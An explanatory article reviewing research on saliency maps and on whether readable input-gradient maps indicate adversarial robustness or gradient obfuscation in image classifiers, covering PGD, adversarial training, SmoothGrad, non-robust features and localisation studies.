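# Saliency maps as evidence of adversarial robustness

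## What are saliency maps, adversarial robustness and gradient obfuscation?

A saliency map is an image that shows how strongly each pixel of a picture affects the output of an image classifier, a program (now usually a neural network) that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's resistance to small changes to a picture that are chosen to make it fail. Researchers noticed that the saliency maps of ordinary networks look like noise, while those of networks that resist attack tend to trace the object in the picture. Some researchers then treated a readable map as evidence that a network is robust, or at least that its defence does more than hide information from attackers.

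### The input gradient and its picture

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers x, one for each colour value of each pixel. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives 150,528 numbers. The classifier computes a score S_c(x) for every class c and predicts the class with the highest score. The input gradient is the list of derivatives of an output, such as one of these scores, with respect to the numbers in x. Each entry is the rate at which the output changes when one colour value changes slightly and all the others stay fixed.

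Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned this list into a picture. They started from a linear classifier, S_c(x) = w·x + b, where the size of each weight in w measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it very close to a given image, and the weights of that function are the input gradient at that image. Simonyan and colleagues computed this gradient by backpropagation (the same procedure that supplies derivatives during training), took the absolute value of each entry, and kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel. The resulting map is brightest where a small change to the pixel would move the score most, and computing it takes a single backward pass.

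These maps carry information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues combined them with colour segmentation to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 localisation contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network was trained without any boxes. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still defines a saliency map this way and adds that the raw maps tend to be noisy. It then covers Grad-CAM, a coarser heatmap computed from a late layer of the network rather than from the pixels. "Saliency map" here always means the pixel-level gradient.

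There is a choice of which output to differentiate, and it matters later. A network usually converts its scores into probabilities p_i that add up to one. Training then minimises a loss, most often the cross-entropy −log p_y, where y is the correct class. The loss is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out how its gradient relates to the gradients of the scores:

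∇L = −(1 − p_y) ∇S_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇S_i

So the loss gradient is a mixture of the score gradients of all the classes. With two classes, it reduces to (1 − p_y)(∇S_other − ∇S_y). A pixel that raises both scores equally is therefore bright in a map of the class score but dark in a map of the loss. Because of the factor 1 − p_y, the whole loss gradient also shrinks towards zero as p_y approaches 1, and finite-precision arithmetic may round it to exactly zero, while the gradient of the class score stays as large as before.

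### Adversarial examples and the search for them

If a classifier correctly assigns an image x to class y, an adversarial example is another valid image, within a distance ε of x, that the same classifier assigns to a different class. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known case, which the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints. A network labels a photograph "panda", but labels it "gibbon" once a pattern too faint to see is added. The pattern changes each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

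The limit ε, called the perturbation budget, is meaningful only with a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows the attacker to shift every value in the image by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 change of 1.0 could move one pixel by 255 levels or a thousand pixels by 8. Budgets in the two norms are not directly comparable. On an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, a change of 8/255 at every value has an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that Croce and Hein use to test networks on the same images.

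Why should such small changes be enough? Goodfellow and colleagues answered with the linear classifier again. Suppose the attacker moves every value by ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. With n values and an average weight of size m, the score changes by εmn. The budget ε stays the same however large the image is, but n grows, and many invisible changes add up to a large one. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, and derived from it the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack:

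x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the signs, and changes each pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

One big step is crude because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this form of it standard. The ℓ∞ version works as follows.

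1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the range of valid pixel values. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds, and then check whether the class has changed.

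Mądry and colleagues ran this attack from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The attack is "white-box", meaning that the attacker needs full access to the network to compute the gradient in step 2. A black-box attacker can only submit images and observe the outputs.

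Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under a stated attack and perturbation budget. Without a proof, this number is only an upper bound on the classifier's accuracy against every attack within that budget, because a better attack may find adversarial examples that the first one missed.

### Adversarial training, AutoAttack and randomized smoothing

The same attack is the core of the most successful defence. Adversarial training looks for network weights θ that solve a min-max problem:

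min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with δ inside the budget

E is the average over the training images. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. Because the network keeps changing, the attack has to be rerun for every batch. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) calculates that with T steps of PGD, each batch takes T + 1 times as much computation as in normal training.

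Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using seven steps of PGD and an ℓ∞ budget of 8 brightness levels. Its accuracy on unmodified images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for a standard network of the same design. Accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty. Croce and Hein later reduced the accuracy of a network from the same work to 44.0%. These declines illustrate why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack. The last drop was small, which is a good sign for the defence.

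Croce and Hein obtained that figure with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, a third looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. On 49 deterministic defended networks from recent papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than reported in all but one case, and in 13 cases it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

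Randomized smoothing instead provides provable robustness. The smoothed classifier returns the class that an underlying network most often predicts for copies of the image with random Gaussian noise added. Cohen and colleagues showed that this prediction cannot change within an ℓ2 radius that grows with the noise level and the winning class's lead. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, they certified 49% of predictions as both correct and stable within a radius of 0.5.

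### When the gradient is no use to the attacker

PGD can fail because there are no adversarial examples within the budget, or because there are many but the gradient does not lead to them. Researchers call the second case gradient masking.

Gradient obfuscation can make a network appear nearly twice as robust as it is. Croce and Hein re-examined a network by Atzmon and colleagues that classified 81.3% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly. PGD on the cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.7%, but an attack with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores reduced it to 41.2%. The network's scores were so large that its probabilities were practically one or zero, and the factor 1 − p_y made the loss gradient round to zero at almost every pixel. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which changes none of the network's decisions, was enough to make ordinary PGD work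 again. Atzmon and colleagues had themselves reported 43.2%, so they had not relied on the weak attack.

Gradient masking can be unintentional. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, found it in networks trained with added noise to protect the privacy of the training data. Under some settings, the success rate of PGD levelled off after about ten steps and never reached 100%. This had led earlier researchers to suppose that private training also made networks more robust. Boenisch and colleagues use the term gradient obfuscation only for masking caused by a defence's design.

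That usage goes back to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which distinguished three kinds of obfuscated gradient.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, typically because the defence contains an operation without a usable derivative. For example, thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros; with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The string changes in jumps, so its derivative is zero between them. Athalye and colleagues attacked the defence by using the real encoding to compute the network's output and a smooth function of similar shape to compute the gradient. This reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding without adversarial training to 0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 50% under its inventors' own attack at the same perturbation budget.

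Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomise the network or its input. One defence randomly resized each image and padded it with zeros before classification, so a gradient computed for one random draw was misleading for the next. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many draws. Their attack reduced accuracy to zero, whereas the strongest attack tried by the defence's inventors had reduced it only to 32.8%.

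Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a network repeatedly, using each output as the next input. PixelDefend did this to "purify" an image, replacing it with a more probable one nearby. Differentiating through the loop is like differentiating through an extremely deep network, in which the derivatives shrink towards zero or grow extremely large. The substitution from the thermometer case also worked here, reducing PixelDefend's accuracy from 46% to 9%.

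Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients: three on shattered gradients, two on stochastic ones and two on vanishing or exploding ones. The new attacks circumvented six of the seven completely and one partly. (The count includes one method for detecting adversarial examples, which its inventors had not put forward as a defence.) The other two defences were adversarial training and a closely related method, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their claimed robustness.

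### Why anyone would look at the map

A failed attack can therefore mean either that the network is robust or that it is fragile but has useless gradients. In 2018, the second explanation was more common among new defences. Saliency maps are an attractive way to tell the two apart because they draw on the same derivatives that the attacker computes in step 2 of PGD. One might expect derivatives that don't help an attacker to produce a meaningless map, so a map that shows a dog where there is a dog would seem to indicate that the derivatives are useful.

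Saliency maps and adversarial attacks use gradients differently, though. Simonyan and colleagues' map uses only the size of each derivative, whereas an ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign. The map is also usually based on the gradient of a class score, while the attack follows the gradient of the loss. In addition, the map describes a single point, but robustness concerns every image within the perturbation budget. Even for a linear classifier with two classes, where the gradient is the same everywhere, the map does not determine robustness. Cohen and colleagues give the ℓ2 distance from an image to the decision boundary as |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, and the saliency map depends only on w. Two such classifiers with the same w and a different b therefore have identical maps for every image, even though an image may be much closer to one classifier's boundary than to the other's.

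Whether a saliency map is good evidence is thus an empirical question. Researchers have drawn two conclusions from readable maps. The first is that the network is robust. The second is that its gradients are not obfuscated, so the failure of a gradient-based attack deserves some trust. The second conclusion is much weaker and does not imply the first. An undefended standard network has unobfuscated gradients, but PGD typically reduces its accuracy to about zero.

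## Why are the saliency maps of standard networks noisy?

The gradients of a standard network are useful to an attacker, yet its saliency maps look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over both object and background. The map may misrepresent how the network decides, because something irrelevant swamps the derivative at any single point. Or the map may be accurate, and the network really does respond to faint, scattered patterns that mean nothing to people. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) raised both possibilities in *SmoothGrad* and admitted that they could not say in advance which was right. If the map is accurate, the noise shows patterns that an attacker can use, but otherwise it need not be a sign of weakness.

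### A nearly straight function with wild slopes

Smilkov and colleagues leaned towards the poor picture. They conjectured that the derivative of a class score fluctuates sharply over tiny distances while the score itself barely moves. A function of a single number shows how this can happen:

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, so its graph looks like the straight line y = x. Its slope, however, is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11. Moving x by 0.0031 can take the slope from one extreme to the other. If x were the brightness of a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, that would be less than one step of an 8-bit image. Differentiation multiplies the sine term's amplitude (0.01) by its frequency (1000), so a term too small to see in the graph dominates the slope.

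Now suppose that a class score is a sum of such terms, w_i x_i + 0.01 sin(1000 x_i), one per pixel value, each with its own weight w_i. The derivative for pixel value i is w_i + 10 cos(1000 x_i). Neighbouring pixels that differ by a few brightness levels fall on unrelated parts of the ripple, so the cosines look random across the image. The saliency map would therefore look like speckle even if the weights traced a dog perfectly.

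Averaging removes the ripple. If we take the slope of f at many points x + z, where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the average tends to

1 + 10 e^(−(1000σ)²/2) cos(1000x)

With σ = 0.001, the slope still swings by about 6 either side of 1. With σ = 0.003, it swings by only 0.11, and with σ = 0.01 the ripple has almost vanished and the slope is 1. Removing the ripple takes a lot of samples, though. With 50, the typical error falls from about 7 to about 1, which is still as large as the slope itself.

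SmoothGrad is this procedure applied to an image. It adds Gaussian noise to the image n times, computes a saliency map M for each copy, and averages the maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the pixel range worked well, and that averaging more than 50 samples hardly changed the maps. They inspected maps of 200 random images, using Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. The averaged maps consistently looked more coherent than the raw ones.

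Smilkov and colleagues also looked for the fluctuation directly. They added noise too faint to see to one image, then moved in a straight line from the original to the noisy copy. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values changed a great deal, even relative to the largest derivative in the whole image. Such jumps are unsurprising in a network built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z, because the gradient changes abruptly whenever a unit switches on or off. Still, this is one pixel in one image, and they called their explanation a conjecture. They allowed that averaging might sharpen maps for some other reason, such as noise affecting different textures differently.

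A clean SmoothGrad map also describes something other than the original network, which is still the network an attacker faces. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the average of the signed gradients is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose score is the original score averaged over the noise. This doesn't hold if one takes absolute values before averaging. For the rippled function, the average absolute slope is about 6.4 instead of 1, because positive and negative slopes no longer cancel. According to *AdaptGrad* (2024), SmoothGrad also adds some noise of its own, because some of the random samples fall outside the valid range of pixel values.

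### Why a noisy gradient need not mean a fragile network

The rippled function can serve as a classifier that chooses class A when f(x) is positive and class B otherwise. At x = 0.3 it chooses A. Since f(x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, it can reach zero only when x is within 0.01 of zero, so an attacker has to move x by at least 0.29. For the plain line y = x, the distance is 0.30. The ripple makes the gradient very noisy but barely reduces robustness.

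Compare g(x) = x + sin(10x). Its slope is 1 + 10 cos(10x), which covers exactly the same range from −9 to 11. But g crosses zero near x = 0.35, only 0.05 away from 0.3. Low, rapid ripples and tall, slow ones can produce equally steep slopes, and only the tall ones bring the decision boundary closer. (Low ripples can also mislead an attacker who follows the slope, which is one cause of gradient masking.)

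Low ripples are less certain to be harmless in an image, because there are so many pixels. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, suggests that gradient noise makes a network overreact to individual pixels and that these small overreactions add up to adversarial examples. If each of the 150,528 values in a photograph had its own ripple of height 0.01, the ripples together could shift the score by about 1,500. Whether that shift matters depends on how far the winning class leads.

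### Gradients that lose their structure with depth

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, identified network depth as a possible source of the ripples. They plotted the slope of untrained ReLU networks with one input and one output at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the slope changed gradually, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

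In a plain network, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is provably 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers. The proof works by counting routes through the network. The gradient is a sum over all these routes, and each route contributes the product of its weights only if every ReLU unit on it is on.

1. For a typical input, half the units in each layer are on, so a fraction 1/2^L of the routes is open.
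2. For two typical inputs, a quarter of the units in each layer are on for both, so a fraction 1/4^L of the routes is open for both.
3. Of the routes open for one input, then, only 1/2^L are open for the other as well. Routes that the two inputs do not share have independent random weights and add nothing to the correlation.

With ten layers, the correlation is below 0.001. It falls much more slowly in residual networks, where skip connections add the input of a block of layers to its output. When these networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the activity in each layer, the correlation shrinks only in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. Balduzzi and colleagues also found this difference in convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10 images, where the structure soon disappeared in the plain networks but was still visible at 50 layers in the residual ones.

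Here the derivatives are correct, but they differ from one input to the next as if at random. Athalye and colleagues use the term "shattered gradients" for a largely unrelated problem, in which an operation in a defence makes gradients missing or wrong.

The theory is a suggestive but rather indirect explanation of noisy maps. It applies to networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce the effect. Two nearly identical images also share far more than a quarter of their active units, so the formula does not cover the tiny displacements that Smilkov and colleagues studied. The experiments compared gradients across images, whereas the speckle in a saliency map is disorder across the pixels of one image. Still, the theory predicts that deep plain networks should have noisier maps than residual networks of the same depth, which can be tested.

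### Irrelevant features that pass through the network

Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, complained that researchers had built several methods on the fluctuation explanation without rigorously checking it. They attributed the noise instead to irrelevant features that pass through the network's ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes the gradient back whenever its input is positive, even if its feature matters little to the decision. If the network does not filter out background features in the forward pass, the background therefore receives gradient in the backward pass.

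To show that saliency maps can highlight useless pixels, Kim and colleagues replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same 10-by-10 patch of random values and trained a network on these images. Test accuracy hardly changed. The patch carried no information about the class, but the saliency maps still highlighted it. Kim and colleagues concluded that the maps can be misleading.

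The derivative on the patch still correctly describes how the score would change if the patch changed. The patch never changed in training, so nothing pushed the network to become insensitive to it. The map therefore accurately shows which pixels an attacker could use, which is what matters for robustness, even though it is misleading about which pixels helped the network to classify.

In another test, Kim and colleagues outlined the object in 100 correctly classified images and switched off internal activations in random order, either on the object or on the background. Losing object features reduced the lead of the correct class much more than losing background features, yet the background features seemed to be active about as often. The team judged this by looking at pictures of the activations and left a proper count to later work.

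Rectified Gradient, a proposed remedy, changes the rule for the backward pass. When a gradient R arrives from the output at a unit with activation a, ordinary backpropagation passes R on if a > 0. Rectified Gradient passes it on only if the product a·R exceeds a threshold, set at a chosen percentile of the products in the layer. At the 98th percentile, only the top 2% of units pass anything on. Suppose a layer has activations 3, 2, 1 and 0 and gradients 1, 10, −100 and 1000. The ordinary rule passes the gradient through the first three units. The products are 3, 20, −100 and 0, so Rectified Gradient with a threshold between 3 and 20 keeps only the second unit, which contributes most to the score. Finally, the method multiplies the surviving gradient by the image and discards negative values.

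The resulting maps put less weight on the background. Kim and colleagues also ran two retraining tests. Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) blanks out the pixels that a method ranks as most important, trains a new network on what is left, and measures its accuracy. Keep-and-retrain (KAR) blanks out the least important pixels instead. Kim and colleagues repeated both tests for fractions from 10% to 90% of the pixels and summarized each test's results as a single number, where lower is better.

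| Ranking of the pixels | ROAR | KAR |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Saliency map | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.5536 | 0.4444 |
| Gradient multiplied by the image | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| Rectified Gradient | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

The raw saliency map ranked pixels no better than chance, and SmoothGrad did hardly better, although its maps are visually appealing. Rectified Gradient performed best, by a clear margin on KAR and a narrow one on ROAR. Some of its advantage may come from multiplying by the image, because doing the same to the ordinary gradient also helps. Smilkov and colleagues had warned that such a product can show edges that come from the photograph and not the gradient. The retraining tests also measure whether pixels carry information that a new network can learn, which is not quite the same as whether the original network relied on them.

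### Patterns that people cannot see

The explanations so far treat the speckle as a distraction. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, however, that standard networks use real patterns in the data which people cannot recognise. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that the average of y·f(x) is clearly positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has changed each image, within the budget, to make y·f as low as possible. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but not under attack. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour robust features over non-robust ones.

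Their main experiment is a relabelling trick:

1. Take a training image, for example of a dog, and pick a target class, such as cat.
2. Change the image within a small budget until a standard network classifies it as a cat. To a person it still shows a dog.
3. Label the changed image "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images only, and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

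To a person, all the images in the new training set appear to have the wrong label. When Ilyas and colleagues picked the target labels at random, the network trained on this set still classified 63.3% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the same method reached 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

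The attack could also have added some visible cat features, and Gabriel Goh, whom Ilyas and colleagues cite, did find a small leak of this kind. A second version of the experiment guards against this with a fixed rule for the targets, such as turning all dogs into cats. A network that learned the visible features would then call dogs "cat" in the test and score below chance. The new network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet, so it must have learned mostly from the faint changes.

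Ilyas and colleagues also concluded that no saliency map can be both faithful to a network and meaningful to people as long as the network relies on non-robust features. On this view, methods that tidy up the map, such as SmoothGrad and Rectified Gradient, do so by hiding features the network uses.

Some adversarial examples do not fit this account. Ilyas and colleagues themselves mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new network cannot learn to classify. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeats the relabelling experiment and calls the exceptions "adversarial bugs", which exploit flaws in one particular set of weights and involve no useful feature of the data.

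Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, accept the result of the relabelling experiment but explain it differently. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature is a direction in the space of neuron activities, and the directions cannot all be perpendicular when there are more features than neurons. A feature i present with strength a_i therefore produces a false trace of feature j, of size a_i⟨f_i, f_j⟩, where f_i and f_j are the features' directions and the brackets measure their overlap. On ordinary images, few features are present at once, so the false traces stay small. An attacker can slightly change many features whose false traces add up on one target feature. The perturbation looks like noise because those features have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

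Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in the pair of networks they examined closely, features overlapped twice as much on average in the non-robust one. They could not alter superposition directly in ResNet18, a real image classifier, and measured it by proxy with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity more accurately in more robust networks. Images attacked with PGD activated 351 features in the last stage on average, compared with 126 for clean images.

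This supports superposition as one cause of vulnerability in real networks, but doesn't show how large a cause it is. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) claims only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. On this account, a saliency map would show real sensitivities, but many of the bright pixels would belong to features unrelated to the class, whose directions happen to overlap with those that matter.

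### Which evidence separates the explanations?

The relabelling experiment is the best evidence that the gradient contains more than jitter. The attacker builds the perturbation by following a standard network's gradient, and if that gradient were only meaningless local variation, a second network with fresh weights could learn nothing from it. The experiment does not show that a single saliency map is free of jitter, because a multi-step attack adds up gradients from slightly different points and jitter can cancel in the sum, as it does in SmoothGrad. If the gradient reflected only a stable faint pattern, it would be roughly the same on two images that nobody can tell apart, but in the example from Smilkov and colleagues' displacement test, the derivatives changed sharply. A single map can therefore contain both jitter and information that another network can learn from.

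SmoothGrad's cleaner maps are weaker evidence than they seem that the speckle is only ripple in the gradient. If a network responded linearly to a faint pattern, averaging would not remove the pattern from the map, because a linear function has the same gradient everywhere. The speckle's disappearance therefore does show that the gradient varies across the neighbourhood. But noise of 10% of the pixel range is about 26 brightness levels, three times the usual attack budget of 8, and it may stop the network from responding to faint patterns. Averaging over noise well below the attack budget would be more telling, because it would remove ripple but leave the sensitivities that an attacker could exploit.

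Changes in training that make the maps cleaner don't show why they were noisy either. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images also sharpened the maps, and adversarial training has a similar effect. Such training could smooth out ripples or make the network stop using faint patterns, and either would improve the map. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) uses SmoothGrad to clean its own maps but still treats it as uncertain whether the noise encodes real features or reflects a limit of the method.

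## Do the saliency maps of robust networks follow the object?

Robust networks tend to have cleaner saliency maps, but researchers have judged the maps by different standards, and a map can do well by one and badly by another. Some looked for a recognisable object in the map. Others measured how much adding noise to the image changes the map, or checked whether the map's bright pixels lie on the object or carry information about the class.

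### What people saw first

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted the loss gradient at individual images. For adversarially trained networks it followed edges and other features that people recognise, while for standard networks it looked like noise. They also ran PGD with a perturbation budget large enough to make the changes obvious. With standard networks this produced a grainy version of the original photograph, and with adversarially trained networks it produced an image that began to resemble the target class. Researchers call gradients like those of the adversarially trained networks perceptually aligned.

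This could have been a quirk of adversarial training, so Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) tested randomized smoothing in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* They took a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet photographs, smoothed it with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, and changed photographs step by step to raise the score of a target class. The ℓ2 budget was 40, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, that changes each color value by about 26 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. The images took on visible features of the target class, much as they did with an adversarially trained network but not with a standard one.

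The amount of smoothing also affected the images. More noise makes a smoothed classifier more robust but less accurate. With a noise standard deviation of 1.0, the procedure tended to produce a single instance of the target class, while with 0.25 it produced fragments of the class scattered across the image. All of this is a visual impression, although Kaur and colleagues chose the starting images and target classes for their main display at random.

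Smoothing itself also makes gradients somewhat more readable, because the gradient of a smoothed score is a signed SmoothGrad average of the underlying network's gradients. Kaur and colleagues averaged over 20 noisy copies at each step. Unlike SmoothGrad on a standard network, this average estimates the gradient of the classifier that an attacker faces. The result still shows that adversarial training is not the only source of readable gradients.

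### Stability under noise

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured one part of the difference by comparing standard and adversarially trained versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 on 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four networks classified correctly. For each photograph, they measured how similar the saliency maps were before and after adding Gaussian noise to the image. Quality here means that the map stays the same when the image changes in ways that should not matter.

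The robust networks' maps were about 36 times as similar as the standard networks' maps by Spearman rank correlation, which compares how two maps rank the pixels. This ratio doesn't show that the robust networks' correlation was high. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the standard networks' average must have been below 0.03, which means noise had almost completely changed how their maps ranked the pixels. With an average that low, even a modest correlation for the robust networks would give a large ratio, as 0.3 against 0.008 does. The robust networks' maps were also more similar by two other measures.

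A saliency map can be stable without following the object. A linear classifier's map is perfectly stable, but it stays where it is when the object moves.

Bansal and colleagues also found that clean-up methods can make a standard network's saliency maps look more like a robust network's. They compared maps of the standard ResNet-50 with the raw gradient of the robust one, using structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images. Raw maps of the two networks scored 0.239 on average. Guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, raised the score to 0.377, and SmoothGrad also made the maps more similar. Anyone who wants to use a map as evidence of robustness therefore needs the raw gradient.

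### Images in which the useful pixels are known

Nobody knows for certain which pixels of a photograph a network needs. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) avoids this problem with an artificial dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image consists of two blocks, stacked vertically in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square with diagonal lines, which is the same for both classes.

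Standard and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the block with the square changed almost none of their predictions. The standard networks' maps nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' maps highlighted the digit and suppressed the square. This held for both a ResNet18 and a simple fully connected network. The main evidence is again a set of example maps, but the viewer only has to judge which half is bright, and we know which half should be.

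Shah and colleagues suspected that the standard networks' maps highlight places where the digit appears in other images, and called this feature leakage. When they tested this by putting the digit on top in every image, the standard networks' maps highlighted only the digit. But feature leakage can't fully explain why maps highlight useless pixels, because the maps highlighted Kim and colleagues' random patch even though no training image had an object under it.

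A simplified dataset shows how leakage and fragility can be connected. Each image has ten values. One of the first five, picked at random, is +1 or −1, which gives the class. The other nine are zero. Shah and colleagues proved that an extremely wide network with one hidden layer has a maximum-margin solution whose gradient is equally large at all five positions where the signal can appear and zero at the other five. In their experiment, a standard network with 10,000 hidden units also weighted the five positions equally.

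Suppose such a network adds up the first five values, which gives 1 for an image of the positive class. An attacker who can change each value by up to 0.35 can lower the sum by 1.75, to −0.75, and flip the class. A network that ignores values between −0.35 and 0.35 resists this attack, because the four zeros still contribute nothing and the signal only falls to 0.65. Its gradient at the original image is zero everywhere except at the signal. When Shah and colleagues trained the network adversarially with a budget of 0.35, its map picked out the signal. How far this result applies to photographs is a theoretical question (see "Why would robustness make gradients readable?").

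Shah and colleagues also tested real images with DiffROAR, a variant of the remove-and-retrain test. They trained one new network on only the top k% of each image's pixel values, ranked by gradient size, and another on only the bottom k%. They then subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's.

A positive result means the bright pixels are more informative than the dark ones. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the result was negative whenever k was below 40%, so a new network learned more from the pixels the map ranked lowest. For adversarially trained ResNets, the result was mostly positive and grew with the perturbation budget used in training. On photographs of house numbers, however, a small standard network also scored above zero, though at k = 10% its robust counterparts scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher.

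Retraining may somewhat inflate the robust networks' scores. If a map traces the object, the pixels that remain form an outline, and a new network could learn to recognize the outline itself. The standard networks' negative scores are harder to dismiss.

### Does the map fall on the object in photographs?

In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) tested whether saliency maps highlight the main object in a photograph. They compared 12 ImageNet networks and nine ways of making a map, including the plain gradient, on 2,000 photographs in which people had drawn a box around the main object. In one test, a map succeeds if its brightest pixel lies inside the box. In a stricter test, a program draws a second box around the map's bright region, and the map succeeds if the overlap is more than half of the area the two boxes cover together. They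 left out photographs in which the object's box filled more than half the image, because on ImageNet as a whole a fixed blob in the centre passes the stricter test about 52% of the time.

Adversarially trained networks did significantly better with the three gradient-based methods (the plain gradient and two relatives that combine many gradients). The difference was not significant with Grad-CAM and similar heatmaps, or with methods that mask or blur parts of the image. Adversarial training thus seems to change the fine pattern of pixel derivatives more than the general region that a network uses. A standard network may well rely on the object even if its saliency map is speckled.

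The study included two ResNet-50s trained with AdvProp, which mixes ordinary and adversarial images. Their results make it harder to draw a simple link between robustness and localisation. The last column of the table gives the success rate on the strict test, averaged over eight of the methods.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
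| Standard | 76.2% | 0.4% | 46.1% |
| AdvProp, five-step attack | 77.0% | 73.6% | 48.1% |
| AdvProp, one-step attack | 77.3% | 69.0% | 50.1% |
| Adversarial images only | 56.3% | 36.1% | 53.3% |

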